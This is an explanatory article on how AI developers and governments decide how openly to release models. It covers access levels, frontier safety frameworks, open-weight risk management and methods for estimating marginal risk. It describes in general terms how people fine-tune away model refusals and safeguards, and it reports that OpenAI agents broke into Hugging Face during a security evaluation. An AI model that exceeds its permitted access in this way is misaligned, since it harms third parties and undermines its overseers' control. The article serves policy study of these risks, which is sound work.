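# Openness and security in AI: how organisations and governments decide what to release

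## What can be opened in AI, and what openness gains and risks

Openness in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people outside the organisation that built a system can inspect, use and change it. Developers decide how open to be with every release, and governments increasingly want a say in that decision. A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text, images or code. The decision matters because anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, train it further and pass it on without the developer knowing.

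When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It later became more closed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which recounts this history, also gives another possible explanation, which is that the secrecy began at about the time the models became worth money. Outsiders have trouble telling the two explanations apart, because caution and commercial interest are both reasons to keep models closed.

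### What there is to disclose

Weights get most of the attention, but a developer can also publish or keep private the research paper that explains the method, the training code, and the training data. Another option is hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send the requests).

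Organisations can also disclose flaws they discover. Some are in the model itself, such as when a certain prompt makes it answer requests it would normally refuse. Others are in other people's software. Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for previously unknown security holes, and it reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts. Publishing such a hole helps the software's owners repair it, but attackers can use the same information until the repair is made.

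In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) grouped the parts of an AI system by what outsiders could do with them. Some parts give access to the model. Training data, documentation and test results help outsiders analyse its risks. Training code, settings and the technical paper help them build a copy. Developers withhold data because of privacy, consent and intellectual property, and code because of competition and fear of misuse.

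### The range of release options

Solaiman also replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More openness makes audits and outside research easier but misuse harder to control. The table below follows the slightly different scale in the *International AI Safety Report*. The example in the last row comes from Solaiman. "Fine-tuning" in the fourth row means further training of a finished model.

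| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
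| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Study and rerun the training too, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restriction on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release has no row here because it means moving down the table, pausing for checks at each stage. For most rows, a developer can also gate access, admitting only users it has vetted. Both methods can fail. Stability AI began to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman judged gating unreliable for downloadable models in particular, since a researcher with a copy can send it to a colleague.

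Solaiman found that large companies tended towards closed releases from 2018 to 2022. That trend has partly reversed. According to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general models that others adapt) were open-weight in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The argument about openness therefore now concerns models close to the frontier (the highest capability that exists at the time).

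### Why open-weight is not open source

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To meet it, a developer must release the model's weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

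The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. Hospitals, for example, cannot publish patient records, and the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce or check a model. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed even without a requirement to release all the data.

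In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) compared open-weight and open-source models by scoring 41 releases on 24 disclosures about pretraining, the main phase of training on bulk data. The 27 open-weight releases averaged about 5 out of 24, and none met the criteria for access to training code or for replicable data. The 14 open-source releases averaged 16. Islam and Zaman concede that part of this gap results from how the models were grouped, since a model counted as open-source only if its developer had published its code and data.

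Developers have also tended to disclose less over time. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell 11 times and rose six times. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the share of downloads going to models with available training data also fell on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Companies that withhold their weights can still disclose other information. The company Writer does not release its weights but scored highly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

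### What openness gains

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the benefits of openness into four groups, beginning with outside scrutiny. For example, Islam and Zaman recount that auditors of C4, a public collection of web text, found material from benchmark tests in it and learned that filtering had removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minorities. Outsiders could hardly have found either problem in a secret collection. But the audit needed open data, which most open-weight releases withhold, so scrutiny is a weaker argument for releasing weights alone.

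Some research cannot be done through an API. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, generally needs the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 let independent groups do safety research on a model near the frontier.

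Adoption and local control matter most to people who cannot or will not send their data to a supplier. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own premises and adapt it to its own notes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. However, open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so there is some doubt about who will pay for the next generation.

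The last group is the spread of power. Power has shifted between developers, but how widely it has spread is less clear. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face. Their share then fell steeply as unaffiliated developers, online communities and later Chinese companies gained. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers took 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek and Qwen may be the start of a new concentration. About 200 models already account for nearly half of all downloads on the platform.

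### What openness risks

A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and, when it hosts the model, puts filters around it. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to modify that few groups can manage it. That protection weakens once one capable group shares a modified model.

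The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the host loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads.

Open and closed models differ most clearly in whether their developer can recall them. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which had over three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. A platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users but won't remove the copies people already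 have.

Flaws in a base model pass to whatever others build on it. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Because downloads are concentrated on a few models, one flaw can appear in many products at once.

People disagree about how much weight all this should carry. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that restrictions need confident evidence of harm, and that the best models in August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Each new generation of models needs a fresh assessment of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are open, and that others might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power if they are closed.

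### A choice that works in one direction

A developer can open a closed model at any time, but once a model is open, nobody can close it again. Suppose a developer does not know whether its model is dangerous. If it waits six months and the model turns out to be harmless, the public has lost six months of use. If it publishes at once and the model turns out to be dangerous, it cannot undo the release. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait, especially when the possible harm is severe and the developer is likely to find out soon whether the model is dangerous.

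Waiting to release a model helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something, and some flaws are found only when outsiders have the weights. Waiting also achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. And a company that profits from keeping its model closed may put off resolving its uncertainty for years.

Irreversibility also disrupts ordinary risk management, which assumes that people can revisit their decisions. Under ISO 31000, the general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each harm would be, and compares the results with criteria it has already set. It then addresses the risks that are too high, by adding a safeguard or dropping the plan, and monitors what happens, which starts the process again. The US National Institute of Standards and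 Technology (NIST) covers much the same work in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

For a hosted model, the cycle can run as intended. The developer finds a new form of abuse through monitoring and adds a filter. Once the weights are public, the developer may still hear of the abuse, but it can no longer treat the risk in copies that other people hold. Tse and colleagues build their framework around this limit. They point out that many existing protocols assume a developer that can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. They want the capability levels that trigger action before release to be more conservative for open weights, because developers can correct so little afterwards.

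### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI made an early experiment of this kind with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (here another word for weights) that it announced in February 2019. The model could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce faked or abusive social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model, the data and the training code, and published a version 8% of the size. It knew that others could rebuild GPT-2, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

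In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with some accusing OpenAI of seeking media attention. In May OpenAI adopted staged release, publishing a larger version and sharing the biggest ones with selected partners. It released a half-size model in August, along with the report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and the full model in November.

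By then a partner team at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size one 6.72, so moving to the full model seemed to add little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, had shown that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. After nine months OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

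That finding is equally consistent with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous and with caution having worked, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Others had meanwhile rebuilt the model. One of them, Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model so easy to replicate, but thought doing so might set a precedent for later models.

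## How risk frameworks turn test results into release decisions

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no published rule for how dangerous a model had to be to be withheld. Developers began writing such rules in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Such documents, called frontier safety frameworks, list the abilities a developer considers dangerous and set out what it will do if a model turns out to have them. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

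### From threat scenario to decision

The process starts with a threat scenario, a concrete account of who might cause what harm and how a model would help them. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, tries to make a chemical or biological weapon. Testers use the scenario to decide what to look for. If such people fail today mainly because they lack laboratory skill, a model's ability to solve practical laboratory problems matters more than its textbook knowledge.

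Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or withhold release. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for this scenario if it can "significantly help" such people obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Ability is only part of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and a capability threshold does not measure either. It is still useful because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, when nobody yet has data on how people will misuse it.

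Testers then evaluate the model. They cannot have anyone build a weapon, so they give the model related questions and tasks and infer its dangerous capabilities from the results. They also have to decide how far below the threshold a model must score to count as safe. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective computing power. The company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about buffers. A low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

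If a model crosses the threshold, or the developer cannot show that it hasn't, the required safeguards apply. For the weapons scenario, Anthropic promises filters that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also promises to protect the model's weights from theft.

Somebody has to judge whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. Under established risk management practice, an organisation should already have set its criteria for this, but Anthropic gives no figure for acceptable risk. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must estimate the residual risk in each scenario and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the decision.

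The last step is review. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI, want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change a model's training data, its tools or the way they release it. They also want periodic checks on the total risk, since small increases from several releases can add up to a large one.

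### Four companies' frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Meta has since moved to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version, so its row describes the company's original framework. "Misaligned" AI means AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

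| Framework | Thresholds | Who decides | What happens when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger protections, and a published argument that the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
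| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment | Internal governance bodies | A written case that the model is safe enough, before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | High and Critical levels for cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes | Senior leaders | At High, no release until the risk falls; at Critical, development stops |

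Company insiders make the decision in every row. At Anthropic, executives normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that helps choose the directors. But if a decision rests heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

The companies also focus on different risks. A model that excelled only at breaking into computers could reach OpenAI's Critical level, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still hold such a model back, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

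The frameworks offer little guidance on open weights. Anthropic discusses weights only as something to protect from theft, and Google DeepMind treats them similarly. Meta has published more model weights than the other three. Tse and colleagues cite its current framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. They also note that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

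Several frameworks let a developer relax its commitments if rivals do not match them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its Critical threshold, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not already cause with other tools.

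The argument for such clauses is sensible, because holding a model back protects few people once a rival has released a comparable one. But each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to decide that it is. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, but repeated adjustments could still gradually lower the standard.

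### What Anthropic did to its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched rising capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the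 whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic still firmly commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

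"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. A model that crossed only the threshold for biological weapons would trigger neither commitment to delay. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

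In April 2026, after readers queried the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. That freedom is useful if the company's leaders are cautious, but it gives outsiders no commitment to hold them to. In exchange, the revision introduced the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which show outsiders more of the reasoning behind a decision to proceed. A weaker promise that a company would keep may be worth more than a stronger one it would abandon under pressure, but the new promise depends on how Anthropic assesses its rivals.

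### A framework for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework, published in November 2026, for developers that give up control of their models. They adopted red lines and yellow lines from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger measures. The new framework adjusts the safety margin for open weights based on four dimensions of a release.

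The deployment environment is where and how people run the model. An organisation that hosts a model controls this environment, but a hospital, a bank or a criminal may run a downloaded model with whatever oversight they choose. The same ability is therefore more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops if the model can be downloaded.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people who might get more out of an open model than its developer intended:

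- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting round refusals
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, with money and computing power comparable to the developer's

A company that hosts a model can try to keep some of these users out, but if the model can be downloaded, all of them can get it, and the most skilled can remove its safeguards and repost it for the rest. Tse and colleagues admit that the difference is less clear in practice, because customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards too.

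An enabling capability is something a model can do that makes a given harm possible. A provider can assess a hosted model's enabling capabilities as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight developer has to test for the worst case, which is what a capable adversary could get the model to do by training it further. A model that looks harmless as released can therefore count as dangerous, so the developer must set a lower warning level for it.

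Societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, offsets the first three dimensions. It is higher when, for example, companies repair their software quickly or DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Open weights can increase it by letting defenders run and adapt a strong model themselves. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outweigh society's resilience.

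The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable even if someone deliberately removes the model's safeguards. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. For a closed model, the usual measures in this zone are checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing how people deploy it. These measures all require a developer between the user and the model, so for open weights, yellow means a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted version while the evaluation of the weights continues. Z.AI followed this pattern in August 2026 with its GLM-5.3 model, which went to vetted security partners before it became available to download.

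Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four dimensions. They recommend a "holistic judgment" and do not say how much lower the threshold should be for open-weight models, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones. Because the framework considers resilience, the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one, but people in both can download it. A cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared place where the model could do serious harm.

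### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company has built a model that finds flaws in business software and writes exploits, working code that uses those flaws to break in. The company sets it 100 simulated break-ins. With its safeguards on, the model succeeds at 10, because it refuses most of the requests and a filter catches others. When testers fine-tune the refusals away, it succeeds at 60. (These numbers are invented, and the framework sets no pass mark.)

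The company first considers a hosted service. All requests pass through its own computers, so it controls the environment. The main threat is users who try to trick the model into helping, and the company can close their accounts. The relevant capability is somewhat above 10, since some tricks will work. Its customers can usually repair a software flaw within a few weeks. The company puts the service in the yellow zone and launches it with identity checks for security professionals, filters for everyone, and monitoring. If a new trick spreads, the company updates the filters.

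Suppose instead that the company wants to publish the weights. It would no longer control where the model runs, and it must consider teams that can repeat the fine-tuning and share the result, so the relevant capability is 60. Resilience improves a little because defenders can run the model on their own networks, but software owners do not fix flaws any faster on the day of release. If 60 is below the red line for cyberattacks, the model is in the yellow zone and the company offers restricted access while it keeps testing. If it crosses the line, the company suspends the release.

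The model is the same in both cases, and it always had the capability behind its score of 60. The hosted service was acceptable only because few outsiders could use that capability. Anyone who stole the weights could use it too, which is why closed developers' frameworks include security.

The company can try again later. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train a new version and find that fine-tuning now raises the score only to 15. Software owners might make repairs much faster. Or a rival might publish an equally capable model, which would reduce the marginal risk of releasing a second one but not the total danger.

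### The Astra pause

In August 2026, a risk threshold changed how OpenAI handled a model in development. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

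OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor Astra whenever it acted by itself as an agent, including during training and tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

Some of OpenAI's actions that summer were also a response to a July incident in which OpenAI agents, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to both events. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. The extra controls on Astra followed more directly from the threshold, and they were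 burdensome. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most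 powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI released the model to the public even though it reached the highest level in the company's framework. Reaching that level delayed some of the work and led to stronger safeguards and narrower access. This is how the framework should work if the safeguards are good enough, but most of the evidence that they were comes from OpenAI. The company also found that it needed rules beyond the framework, and it announced plans to revise the framework to cover training and release together. Nearly all the measures that made the release acceptable depended on OpenAI keeping the weights, so it could not have published them on the same terms.

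### Vague thresholds and different tolerance for risk

Many of the thresholds are vague. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on a model breaking into "many" hardened systems, but gives no number. Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold as then defined, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

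Both companies acted before they were sure. Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, although it had judged the model below the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This is a reasonable way to handle an unclear threshold, but it works only if a developer will admit doubt about a product it wants to sell.

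The required safeguards can be vague as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic has deliberately made its requirements less specific too. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This leaves room for better safeguards not yet invented, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken a commitment.

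Developers also assess themselves under these frameworks. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of models that cross major thresholds, praised OpenAI for disclosing so much about Astra but objected that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Anthropic's account of its first year under its policy has the same weakness. The company listed four ways it had fallen short, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and itself judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

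The developers reply that they are bringing in outsiders, who advise them but do not make the decisions. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic plans to have independent experts with no financial interest in the company read almost unredacted versions of its Risk Reports and publish their views. For now, it has to do this only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

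Even with perfect tests and honest reviewers, people would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list setting that level as one of the field's open problems, and the frameworks approach it differently. Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Meta, in its first framework, asked whether a catastrophe would be impossible without the model. Tse and colleagues ask how much harm society can absorb, and leave out the risk of people losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Anthropic, by contrast, has a threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI. A model might speed up medical research but also slightly raise the chance of a terrible attack, in a way that other tools already allow. It might pass Anthropic's test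 because of its medical benefits and Meta's because other tools already make the attack possible, but fail a test based only on the size of the danger.

Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that hosts its model keeps some control over the consequences, but one permissive developer can decide for everyone by releasing a model's weights. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It argues that a company holding back alone loses ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to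 cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not yet proposed where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

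## Estimating how much risk a release adds

Many developers now assess how dangerous a model is by itself and also estimate the marginal risk of releasing it, or how much the release adds to existing dangers. Meta's original test for critical risk was a strict version of this comparison with existing dangers. The usual starting point for estimating marginal risk is a six-step method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted from computer security in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

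### The six steps

An analyst applies the method to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps using the same models.
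6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and reached different conclusions. The first was criminals using open models to find software flaws. Attackers and defenders had long used automated tools for this, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it, so the marginal risk looked low. The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made these with Photoshop for years, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and a novice could then use the result. The models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop their spread. The marginal risk was considerable, and victims had already suffered harm.

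Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six may still be right, but they do not show by themselves that open models increase risk.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. The low figure for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant help beyond what people could find on the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices who could use several leading models did biosecurity knowledge tasks about four times as accurately as novices who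 had only internet search. The earlier finding therefore no longer holds for knowledge, which is only one part of making a weapon.

### The method as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their steps translate into one. For each group of attackers:

**added harm = number of actors × chance that each attempts an attack × change in success rate × harm per success**

The analyst adds up the harm from each group and subtracts the harm that defenders prevent with the same model. This formula assumes that the release does not change how many people attempt an attack. If the model makes an attack easy enough to attract new attackers, the analyst has to multiply attempts by success rate both with and without the release, and compare the results.

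*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to real types of attack, such as ransomware against small businesses. It sorts attackers by capability and estimates the risk from each scenario, first without AI and then assuming the attackers make full use of AI.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into company networks. The only equally capable model is closed, and its host monitors its users. All the numbers in this example are invented.

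| | Amateur criminals | Professional gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance that each attempts an attack in a year | 10% | 50% |
| Success rate with the closed model | 2% | 20% |
| Success rate with the open model | 5% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Added harm per year | $3 million | $10 million |

If defenders use the open model to avert $4 million of harm a year, the release adds $9 million. Total harm from these attacks rises from $22 million to $31 million.

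Now suppose that a rival published an equally capable open model last month. Attackers already succeed 5% and 30% of the time, and defenders already have their $4 million benefit. The second release does not change these figures, so it adds no harm or benefit. The model is as dangerous as before, and society still suffers $31 million of harm a year, but there is no longer a reason to withhold the model.

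The added risk also depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If attackers can already trick the closed model often enough to succeed 4% and 28% of the time, the open release adds only $3 million of harm, which is less than the $4 million defenders save. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

A release can add harm even when an equally capable open model is already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined companies that relax their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. They found that misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice,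 also increase with the number of users, even if other models are available. The same doubts apply when a developer publishes an open model comparable to an existing one.

A developer might also count models that do not exist yet. If a rival is sure to publish an equal model in three months, releasing now adds three months of extra harm, or $2.25 million in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that this reasoning could lead to each company behaving recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

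### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

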